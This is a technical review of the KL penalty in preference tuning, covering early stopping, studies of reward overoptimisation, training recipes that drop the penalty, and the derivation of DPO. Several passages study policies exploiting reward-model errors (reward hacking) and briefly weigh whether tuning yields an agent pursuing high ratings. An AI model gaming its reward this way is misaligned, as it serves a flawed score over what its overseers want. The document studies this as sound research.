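Another reader asked how far apart the penalised and early-stopped policies were, but the researcher did not have the data. Two policies can be equally far from the reference policy and still be far from each other. In the three-response example, mirror descent and the plain gradient reached policies about 2.2 to 2.3 nats from the reference. The KL of the mirror-descent policy from the plain-gradient policy is about 2.4 nats, so they differ from each other about as much as either differs from the reference.

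*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses the result from an AI safety perspective. It treats stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit form of KL regularisation, like PPO's limit on each step. It interprets the 2022 experiment as suggesting that the choice between explicit and implicit regularisation probably matters little in practice, as long as training uses one of them. It also expresses doubt that the formal equivalence with Bayesian inference holds for the implicit forms.

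*Conditioning Predictive Models* is mainly about what kind of system tuning produces. A tuned model might still be a text predictor that now predicts only highly rated text, or it might have become an agent that pursues high ratings. Both could earn the same reward in training but behave differently in new situations. The 2022 experiment measured reward but not how the policies generalised, so the matching gold rewards can't settle which kind of system tuning produced. The unequal proxy rewards do show that the policies differed in some way.

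### What later studies compared

Gao and colleagues asked other researchers to check their results in new settings. Two studies from the following year are relevant to the KL penalty. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) removed the penalty from PPO runs that trained only a small part of the model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to stop a model from losing earlier skills. More recently, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used the KL penalty as a baseline for new methods.

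| Study | Policies | KL penalty compared with | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | no penalty; other divergences | win rate after 100 steps; checkpoints also plotted against KL |
| Lin and colleagues | mainly OpenLLaMA 3B | averaging the weights | reward against loss of earlier skills |
| *Behavior-Supported Regularization* | Alpaca 7B | no penalty; limits on reward; groups of reward models; a new method | gold reward during training; penalty strengths and the new method also plotted against KL |
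| *Gradient Regularization*, summaries | Pythia 1B | replacing the reference policy | gold reward against KL |
| *Gradient Regularization*, instructions | Qwen 2.5, up to 3B | no penalty; two new methods | win rate with early stopping |

None of the four studies was designed to repeat the direct comparison from 2022, which would require running the same algorithm with and without a penalty and measuring each run's gold reward at the same KL. Their policies are also small by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

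### Removing the penalty when few weights can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices. Sun and colleagues used LoRA to tune LLaMA 7B with PPO, training about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. Language models judged the answers to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

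The supervised model that PPO started from won 37.0% of these comparisons. After 100 steps, the policy with the standard KL penalty won 46.7%, and the policy with no penalty won 48.2%. The win rate was 47.5% with a version of the penalty that ignores tokens the policy has made less likely. It was highest, at 49.8%, with a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their mixture.

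Each figure is an average over three runs, and the runs differed little. But testing on only 805 instructions gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Every policy answered the same instructions, so comparisons between them are more precise than this, but the gap between 46.7% and 48.2% is still small. The unpenalised policy also wrote longer answers. When asked for short biographies, it averaged 218 tokens, compared with 171 for a penalised policy, and language-model judges may rate longer answers more highly.

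By step 180, the KL of the unpenalised policy was about six times that of the policy with the standard penalty, yet unpenalised runs still won 47% to 49% of comparisons. KL could still matter, and longer runs could still overoptimise strongly, because on the curve from the 2022 experiment two policies can have equal gold reward on opposite sides of the peak. For example, if one policy had reached 36% of the KL at the peak and the other 2.1 times that KL, a sixfold difference, both would keep about 90% of the peak gain.

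The plot of win rate against KL is more informative. It combines checkpoints from steps 20 to 180 across several penalties and runs. As KL increased, win rates generally rose sharply and then declined. The best win rates were between 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that early stopping improves the policy and saves computation, but they did not test whether penalised and unpenalised checkpoints with the same KL had different win rates.

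They also trained a policy to increase its KL. Reward rose with the square root of KL until KL reached about 0.16 nats per token, then levelled off or started to fall. A stopping rule based on KL relies on KL growing because the policy is optimising reward, and this run shows that KL can grow for other reasons.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the penalty was unnecessary because LoRA already restricted the weights. Testing this requires training all the weights without a penalty, which they lacked the computing power to do. The publicly available policy they used for comparison had all its weights trained with a penalty, so the comparison can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of the penalty.

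### Averaging the weights to preserve earlier skills

Preference tuning can damage skills a model learned in pretraining, which researchers call the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues measured it with tests of common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and translation from French. They mainly trained by sampling several responses to each prompt, fine-tuning the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeating the process with the updated model.

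As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation deteriorated throughout training, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. The best time to stop therefore depended on which skill mattered.

Lin and colleagues tested early stopping, penalties on how far the weights moved, LoRA and a penalty on changes in output probabilities. All of these preserved skills at the cost of reward. Averaging the weights gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. This method trains the model to the end and then combines its weights with the starting weights:

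(1 − a) · starting weights + a · final weights,

where a lies between 0 and 1. A developer can try many values of a without further training.

Early stopping favours changes in steep directions, whereas averaging the tuned and untuned models keeps the same fraction of every change. Lin and colleagues give a different reason for the success of averaging, based on a simplified model of classification. In that setting, the tuned and untuned models rely on partly different features, and the averaged model can use both. In their experiments, averaging only the lower layers, which different tasks are more likely to share, improved both the reward and the other skills.

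In a separate comparison using PPO, averaging also gave a better trade-off between reward and loss of skills than a KL penalty did. This doesn't show whether the penalty works better than early stopping, which the paper tested with the other training method. The paper reports neither gold reward at matched KL nor the point at which overoptimisation begins.

### Avoiding unfamiliar responses instead of large KL

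*Behavior-Supported Regularization* reused the synthetic design with newer models. A gold reward model based on Llama 3 8B relabelled 30,000 comparisons, and three smaller models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, learned proxy rewards from those labels. The policy was Alpaca 7B. Most baseline methods, which included PPO with and without a KL penalty, still showed overoptimisation.

The new method tries to identify responses that the reward model can't score reliably. The reward model is also trained to predict the next token in its own training data. If the policy produces a token that these predictions rule out, the method assigns the resulting text the lowest possible value. It doesn't change the values of other tokens, whereas a KL penalty would penalise any large change from the reference policy.

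The proxy reward was less reliable on responses with unfamiliar tokens. Each test compared a response from training with one from the starting model. The proxy and gold models agreed on which was better in 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only familiar tokens, but in 58.1% when they contained unfamiliar ones. In the baseline runs, overoptimisation coincided with a sharp rise in the number of unfamiliar tokens.

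In plots of gold reward against KL, penalised policies improved consistently only near the starting model, whichever coefficient was used. The new method avoided overoptimisation at KL values where the penalised policies were already getting worse. The overlap that Gao and colleagues saw therefore applies to policies trained by PPO with different penalty strengths. An objective that steers the policy towards other responses can produce a different curve, so gold reward doesn't generally depend on KL alone.

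### Does a penalty help a run that also stops early?

The closest recent test comes from *Gradient Regularization*, published in 2026. Its main idea is that errors in a reward model often appear as sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy greatly changes the reward. The proposed method therefore maximises

average reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²,

where the gradient is that of the average reward with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength. At a sharp peak, small shifts in the weights produce large gradients, so the extra term favours flatter regions. The paper's supporting proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, so the evidence for language models has to come from experiments.

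In one experiment, researchers tuned Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1-nano. They stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the policy's answers with reference answers on test prompts.

| Win rate against the reference answers | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
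| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with a periodically replaced reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All the runs used early stopping, and the KL penalty still added between 4 and 9 percentage points to the win rate. This is evidence that the two are not interchangeable, although the comparison is not perfectly even. The researchers searched for the best strength of each regulariser, which gave those methods several chances to do well, while a run without regularisation has no strength to adjust. They also compared the best win rates without matching KL, so the policies may have stopped at very different distances from the reference.

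The training algorithm may explain part of the disagreement with the 2022 result. Clipping limited each update in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, but it could never have taken effect in the newer runs, which made one update per batch of responses. A KL penalty may therefore have made more difference in the newer runs.

A second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat human-written summaries in 62.2% of comparisons with a fixed KL penalty, and in 78.1% when training periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the fixed penalty was marginally better, at 82.5% against 82.0%. The finding that a weaker fixed penalty could not match a changing reference comes from the Pythia runs. Both methods used a KL penalty, so the comparison can't show what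 an unpenalised run would have achieved at the same KL.

In the Pythia runs, stopping each stage as soon as the reward levelled off would also have prevented a later improvement in the reward model's accuracy. After each replacement of the reference, the reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward had stabilised, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's current responses. The next stage then began with a more accurate reward model, without any retraining.

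## Why did preference tuning adopt the KL penalty, and who now omits it?

The KL penalty became standard in RLHF, although early stopping needs no extra term in the objective and could match the penalty on gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Researchers had adopted the penalty years before that experiment, and the reasons they gave had little to do with early stopping.

### From melodies to instructions

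Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used the penalty to improve computer-generated music. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, with a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the pretrained network. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data, which earlier reinforcement-learning methods had overwritten, and to keep its output varied. They also thought hand-written rewards could not be fully trusted. The paper also applies the method to molecules written as strings of characters.

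The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory. Ψ-learning, one of the methods that Jaques and colleagues adapted, penalizes divergence from the previous iteration's policy. They penalized divergence from the pretrained network instead.

They also tested a simpler reward, r + β·log π_ref(y|x), which is higher for responses that are likely under the pretrained network but has no entropy term. The policy that maximises this reward always gives the highest-scoring response. In the three-response example at β = 1, the reward is −0.1 for A, −1.3 for B and −6.2 for C, so the best policy always gives A. With the full KL penalty, the best policy gives A 77% of the time.

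In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when they tuned GPT-2 on human preferences. They too wanted varied output, and they wanted to keep the policy where the reward model was still valid. They also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in style tasks, where labellers judged whether a continuation was positive or vivid. In those tasks the penalty was part of the definition of a good answer, and it would have been needed even with a perfect model of the labellers' judgements of style.

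To keep the reward model valid, they also collected new comparisons from the current policy and retrained the reward model during the run. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. On the style tasks, the new comparisons made little difference.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and gave two reasons for it. It encourages the policy to explore instead of collapsing to a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on. People preferred the summaries from their tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. This is strong evidence for the whole method,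 but it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason for the KL penalty, which was to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model. One of its original purposes had been to preserve the model's earlier skills, but it did not fully do this. InstructGPT models trained with the penalty got worse on public language benchmarks, so they added a separate term that kept training the model on pretraining text. Adding this term had little effect on labellers' preferences.

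None of these stated reasons involves a comparison with early stopping, and most would support any method that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Some of the best-known arguments for the penalty came later, so they are reasons to keep it but can't explain why researchers adopted it. Korbak and colleagues published their Bayesian interpretation in 2022, and *RLHF Deciphered* presented it as theoretical support for the penalty in 2024. The formula for the optimal policy gained a practical use in 2023, when DPO was derived from it.

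### Does the penalty do anything that early stopping can't?

The penalty's clearest advantage is that it defines a target. A developer who relies on early stopping has to find a new stopping point after changing the optimiser or learning rate. A penalised run still moves towards the same tilted policy after such a change, and exactly when it stops matters less once KL has levelled off. Real runs get only part of this benefit, since Ziegler and colleagues' runs ended short of the optimum and varied with the random seed.

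The argument that the penalty preserves variety is weaker. Early stopping also preserves some of the policy's initial randomness, and in a long training run the penalty preserves variety only if β is large enough relative to the reward gaps.

The penalty also acts on each prompt separately, so training can continue on slow prompts after others have settled. This is an advantage over early stopping, but it helps little on prompts with very large reward gaps, where both methods fail.

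Developers can also adjust β to meet a target KL. But a stopping rule can use the same measurement, so this is more a reason to measure KL than to penalise it.

Developers usually combine a KL penalty with early stopping, since a run with a penalty still has to end and someone has to choose a checkpoint. In *PrAg-PO*, a study of training on mathematics problems, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with β = 0.001, tested checkpoints at regular intervals and reported the best results. They chose those checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmarks they reported, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

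Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used stopping rules in a search for good training settings, including KL coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005. Their program abandoned a trial if, for several steps in a row, KL rose too quickly, the reward fell sharply, or the reward stayed at zero. In one test, the settings found with these rules gave 88.2% accuracy, and those found without them gave 86.4%. The rules saved time for more promising trials but did not determine when the final run should end.

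### What the penalty costs

The penalty requires a second model, the reference policy, which has to process every sampled response. A reference policy with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training with LoRA can avoid the extra copy, because switching off the LoRA weights recovers the reference policy. A stopping rule based on a validation score needs no reference policy, and one based on KL needs it only for occasional measurements. KL estimates are also noisy, and some common ways of using them give the wrong gradient.

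A more basic objection is that the reference policy is somewhat arbitrary. It is whatever supervised fine-tuning produced, and staying close to it has no value in itself. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, describes trying a moving average of the weights during training as the reference. The developers wanted to control entropy, or how varied the policy's tokens were, and found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit by hand. A direct entropy bonus was unstable, because with the same coefficient, entropy fell on mathematics alone but rose excessively on a mixture of mathematics and code.

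The penalty also applies equally whether the reference policy is confident or uncertain. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes multiplying the penalty at each token by a power of the pretrained model's certainty, which gives the policy more freedom where that model is unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty when models trained on addition had to handle longer numbers. The paper acknowledges that the approach does not help when the pretrained model is confident and wrong.

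### Where the penalty is still normal

When the reward comes from a model fitted to human comparisons, the policy can exploit that model's errors, so the main reason for the penalty still applies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Lambert both describe the penalty as typical of RLHF.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, also treat the penalty as part of current practice. They distinguish it from clipping, which stabilises training by keeping each update close to the current policy. The two restraints keep the model close to different policies, and He and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the trade-off between them. They combine the restraints in one objective, which becomes a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, and report better results than standard RLHF.

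These works describe the usual method, so they support the claim that the penalty is still normal with learned rewards. They don't survey companies' practices, so they don't show how many of the latest commercial models use it.

### Who has dropped it

Much recent reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with verifiable rewards. A program checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. The program is much less likely than a reward model to give a bad answer like C a high score, so there is less overoptimisation to prevent. Lambert gives this as the reason the penalty is now less important.

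The table lists settings that recent works report. DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO, and VeRL and open-instruct are open-source training software.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | Lu and colleagues |
| VeRL's recommended settings | 0.001 | Chen and colleagues |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | Lambert |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO | no penalty | Lu and colleagues |
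| GLM-5, Kimi K3, TMax | no penalty | Lambert |

GLM-5 and Kimi K3 are large models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Kimi K3's recipe has no reference policy. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer's command line. In its developers' tests, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final version.

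With a verifiable reward, lowering β from 0.001 to zero hardly changes the optimal policy. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 has e^1000 times the reference policy's odds of a right answer. On any problem that the reference policy can sometimes solve, the optimal policy is therefore almost always right, as it would be without a penalty. A coefficient this small can still affect how training proceeds.

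### Tests of a stronger penalty

Lu and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent the collapses that often end long runs of this kind. They trained models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on about 8,500 mathematics problems. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.04 delayed the collapse, but accuracy was much lower than with their method, which has no KL penalty and varies the wording and format of the prompts. They concluded that the strong penalty restricted exploration and kept the policy too close to the original model.

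The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this loss, since at β = 0.04 the odds of a right answer still grow by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion. The penalty is therefore more likely to cause the loss by slowing or distorting training than by changing the optimal policy.

Lu and colleagues' other comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect. A version of DAPO was 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than GRPO with β = 0.001, depending on the model. But that version both dropped the penalty and changed the clipping limits, so either change could have produced the gain.

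Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, ran a more controlled test. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters using DAPO until its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was about to fall. Then they continued from that checkpoint with several penalty strengths, using the checkpoint itself as the reference policy. (When they used the original model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.)

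| β after the best checkpoint | What happened to the AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0 | fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | fell later; at 0.1, it rose briefly first |
| 1 | stayed stable but stopped improving |

Choosing the best checkpoint is early stopping, so the strongest penalty did little more than preserve a policy that a developer could have kept by ending the run. The weaker penalties delayed the decline, but the developer would still have had to stop in time.

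This decline is closer to overfitting than to over-optimisation, the term Huang, Wu and colleagues use. The training reward kept rising while the validation score fell, even though the program checked answers in the same way on both sets of problems.

They give two reasons why the penalty did not solve the problem. First, the direction of the divergence lets the policy abandon most of the reference policy's ways of solving a problem with little penalty. Consistent with this, they found that increasing β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), but KL(π_ref‖π), which grows when the policy drops answers, fell much more slowly. Second, a large β discourages helpful changes as well as harmful ones. They saw the same pattern with both k2 and k3 in the loss, so the choice of estimator does not explain it.

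Their remedy puts the reference policy into the training data. For each problem, they add one correct solution written by the reference policy to the group of sampled responses. They also optimise a mixture of the two policies,

α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref,

instead of π alone. This relaxes the clipping limit for responses that are likely under the reference policy. With the usual upper limit of 1 + ε, a response's probability can rise in one batch to

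(1 + ε)·π_old + ε·((1 − α)/α)·π_ref

before clipping takes effect, where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. If ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a response that has fallen from 10% under the reference policy to 1% can recover to 3.2% in one batch, instead of 1.2%. They report that scores kept improving over longer runs. The method needs a reference policy that can already solve the problem and a reliable way to check the solution, so it doesn't transfer easily to preferences.

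### On-policy training stays close anyway

A policy trained without a KL penalty does not necessarily move far from its starting point. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β = 0 in which the reward rose over about a million training responses, while KL rose at first and then fluctuated. *RL's Razor* partly explains why.

The study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had diverged less from their starting point, as measured by KL, and had forgotten less. This is consistent with the R² of 0.96 between KL and forgetting.

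Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own responses, and it can make bad responses less likely. The researchers separated these features and found that training on the model's own responses accounted for the whole difference. Making bad responses less likely had no discernible effect.

A small example shows why on-policy training might have this bias. Suppose the reference policy gives a common right answer 30% of the time, a rare right answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. The closest policy that is always right keeps the two right answers in a three-to-one ratio, and its KL from the reference is 0.92 nats. The KL is 1.20 nats for a policy that always gives the common answer and 2.30 nats for one that always gives the rare answer. On-policy training mostly samples and reinforces the common answer, so it tends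 to end near the solutions with lower KL. Supervised fine-tuning moves towards whatever answer the demonstrations contain, which could be the rare one or something the model would almost never write.

The R² is for KL(π_ref‖π), but the usual penalty limits KL(π‖π_ref). If ARMOR's measurements hold more generally, a penalty may reduce KL(π‖π_ref) much more than KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence that predicts forgetting. No experiment described here tests the two findings together.

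Lambert also reports a study of visual navigation in which models trained with directions such as "north" were tested with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. Like *RL's Razor*, the study compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not runs with and without a KL penalty. A tendency towards low KL also does not protect against a faulty reward model, since some harmful behaviour requires very little KL.

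### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Agents that use tools have made another kind of drift more urgent, between the copy of the policy that generates responses (the sampler) and the copy that learns from them (the trainer). A single task can involve dozens of steps and take minutes, so developers don't wait for every task to finish before updating the model. By the time a response arrives, the trainer may be several updates ahead of the version that generated it.

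The two copies can assign different probabilities to the same text even when their weights are identical, because fast text-generation software rounds numbers differently from training software. These small differences accumulate over a long response. If the log-probabilities of individual tokens differ by independent errors of about 0.01, the log-probability of a 10,000-token response typically differs by about 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. Lambert reports that in TMax there was no instability when tasks took fewer than five turns, and that instability increased beyond ten.

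A penalty towards the original model doesn't correct this mismatch, so recent recipes limit the difference between trainer and sampler instead. PPO's clipping does this using the ratio of the two probabilities for each token, but ratios can be misleading for rare tokens. A token that rises from 0.01% to 0.03% has a ratio of 3, while one that rises from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2, within the usual limit, even though its probability has changed by 500 times as much.

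DPPO, a 2026 variant of PPO, therefore measures how much probability has moved and excludes tokens from the update when the change is too large. Lambert describes related methods in the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi, which also exclude tokens when the trainer and sampler assign them probabilities that differ too much.

In September 2026, Zhang proposed keeping a KL penalty but measuring it from the sampler. If μ is the sampler's policy, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

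β·log( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. The method adjusts the trainer so that the two sides agree as closely as possible on the sampler's own responses. The probability ratio appears only inside a logarithm, so a ratio of 1,000 enters the calculation as 6.9. The token-level version needs one response per prompt, where GRPO needs a group, and neither version needs a separate reference model. The sampler's recorded probabilities account for both old weights and differences in software.

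This returns the penalty to the form it had in Ψ-learning, before Jaques and colleagues tied it to a pretrained network. Because each update starts from a recent policy, the penalty limits the size of each step but, as in mirror descent, not the total distance from the original model. A developer who replaces the old penalty with this one therefore needs another way to limit that distance, and the simplest is to stop training early.

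## What does the KL term do in the derivation of DPO?

The derivation of DPO requires the KL penalty, although reinforcement learning can work without it, as the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 show. The DPO loss comes from the formula for the tilted policy, which is the optimum of the penalised objective. The derivation solves this formula for the reward, so that a policy can take the place of the reward model when training fits human comparisons.

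### From the tilted policy to a loss

For a reward r, the tilted policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The three-response example provides a check. At β = 1, log Z is 0.16.

| Response | π_ref | π* at β = 1 | log(π*/π_ref) | After adding log Z |
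|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.767 | −0.16 | 0 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.231 | 0.84 | 1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.00171 | 2.84 | 3 |

The last column contains the original rewards. Even without log Z, the log-ratios differ by the same amounts as the rewards: B is 1 above A, and C is 3 above A.

This matters because Z(x) is unknown for a language model, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the formula for each reward gives

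P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β·log Z(x) − β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − β·log Z(x) ).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two log Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. If people compared answers to different prompts, the terms would differ and the unknown quantity would remain.

Rafailov and colleagues then replace π* with the policy being trained, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing the implicit reward as

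r̂(x,y) = β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

the DPO loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ],

averaged over the comparisons. This is the loss used to train a reward model, with r̂ in place of the reward model's score. A policy that minimises it has learned a reward and is already the tilted policy for that reward, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so the gradient of the loss is

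∇L(θ) = −β · E[ σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

A training step follows the negative of this gradient and so favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the factor is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.05 once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 if it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

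When people disagree about a pair, some updates raise the implicit reward gap and others lower it. Suppose 73% of people prefer B to A, as a reward gap of 1 implies. The updates balance when σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)) = 0.73, so the implicit reward gap is also 1. This holds for any β, but the policy depends on β because the log-ratios of B and A differ by 1/β.

### The loss computes no KL divergence

KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over responses sampled from the current policy, but DPO does not sample any. The code in Lambert shows that the loss for each comparison uses only four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference. The reference log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once before training and then remove the reference model from memory.

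*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference policy. Lambert goes further, saying that β sets the KL distance. For a given reward, β does set the KL distance at the optimum, but no term in the DPO loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

Two policies can even have the same loss and very different KL. Suppose the comparisons for the three-response prompt involve only A and B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The tilted policy at β = 1 is 0.08 nats from the reference. A policy that gives A 7.7%, B 2.3% and C 90% has the same ratio of A to B, so it has the same loss, but it is 8 nats from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that DPO and a related loss control the ratio within a pair without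 controlling either probability.

### What the penalty contributes

The derivation first needs a single best policy for each reward, which the KL penalty guarantees.

The derivation also needs to get from a policy back to its reward. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the tilted policy, so Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by such a constant as equivalent. If β is positive and π_ref gives every response some probability, exactly one reward in each equivalent set has the form β·log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. In the example, rewards of (0, 1, 3) and (5, 6, 8) are equivalent, and at β = 1 the reward in their set with this form is (−0.16, 0.84, 2.84). Fitting a policy instead of a reward can therefore capture every pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could describe, as long as the policy can be any distribution.

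The reference policy appears in the loss because the penalty measures divergence from it. An entropy bonus with the same weight would also give a unique optimum, proportional to exp(r/β), and the derivation would work with β·log π(y|x) as the implicit reward. But the optimum would no longer favour responses that are likely under the reference model. In the example with β = 1, the optimal probability of C would be 84%, compared with 0.2% under the KL penalty.

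### What happens without the penalty

If β is zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. For responses A, B and C, rewards of (0, 1, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (0, 2.9, 3) all lead to a policy that always gives C, so we can infer from the policy which response is best but not the gaps between the rewards. If two responses tie for the highest reward, there are also many optimal policies for that one reward function. Setting β to zero in the DPO loss makes every implicit reward zero, so the loss is log 2 for every policy and the gradient is zero.

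Early stopping produces a definite policy from a given run, but in general no formula recovers the reward from that policy. In the three-response example, suppose a developer follows the plain gradient without a penalty and stops when A and B each have a probability of 50%. Relative to A, the log-ratios are then 2.2 for B and 1.1 for C, while the rewards are 1 for B and 3 for C. No value of β can scale these log-ratios to match the rewards, because B has the higher log-ratio even though C has the higher reward.

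The early-stopped policy contains hardly any information about C's reward. If that reward were 0 instead of 3, every probability in the policy would change by less than 0.001, because C was too rare to affect the run. In the tilted policy at β = 0.5, which has almost the same KL, the same change in reward would cut C's probability from 2.4% to 0.006%.

An early-stopped policy also depends on the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the training examples, so any formula for the reward would have to include the whole training history. Searching for a reward that reproduces the policy would require repeating the training run for every candidate reward.

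Mirror descent is the exception. After k steps of size η it reaches the tilted policy with β = 1/(kη), so the reward is

r(x,y) = (1/(kη)) · log( π_k(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

Substituting this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss with β = 1/(kη). The derivation works with early stopping here because each step of mirror descent is itself a KL-penalised problem.

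An L2 penalty on the weights also fails to give a usable formula for a language model. If the penalty is ½α times the squared distance from the starting weights θ₀, then at the optimum

α · (θ − θ₀) = E[ r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ],

where the average runs over prompts and responses drawn from the policy. With one prompt and a separate logit for each response, this reduces to α·(θ_a − θ₀,a) = π(a)·(r(a) − r̄), which one can solve for the reward up to a constant. But a language model's weights are shared by all its responses. The condition supplies one equation per weight, each combining the rewards of every response to every prompt. There are far more possible responses than weights, so many different rewards satisfy the same equations.

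A KL penalty faces the same difficulty once one optimises over weights. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when β is large, the best weights are approximately

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · g,

where F is the Fisher information matrix and g is the gradient of the average reward at the reference policy. (If F has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.) This is one natural-gradient step of size 1/β, and any two rewards with the same g lead to the same weights. DPO avoids the difficulty by solving a different problem first. KL depends only on the output probabilities, so one can find the best of all possible distributions without mentioning weights. An L2 penalty has no meaning until someone specifies the network.

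### Other divergences that would work

KL is not the only penalty that permits the derivation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalise DPO to a family of penalties called f-divergences:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives KL(π‖π_ref). At the optimum, every response must satisfy

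r(x,y) = β · f′( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x) − a(x,y).

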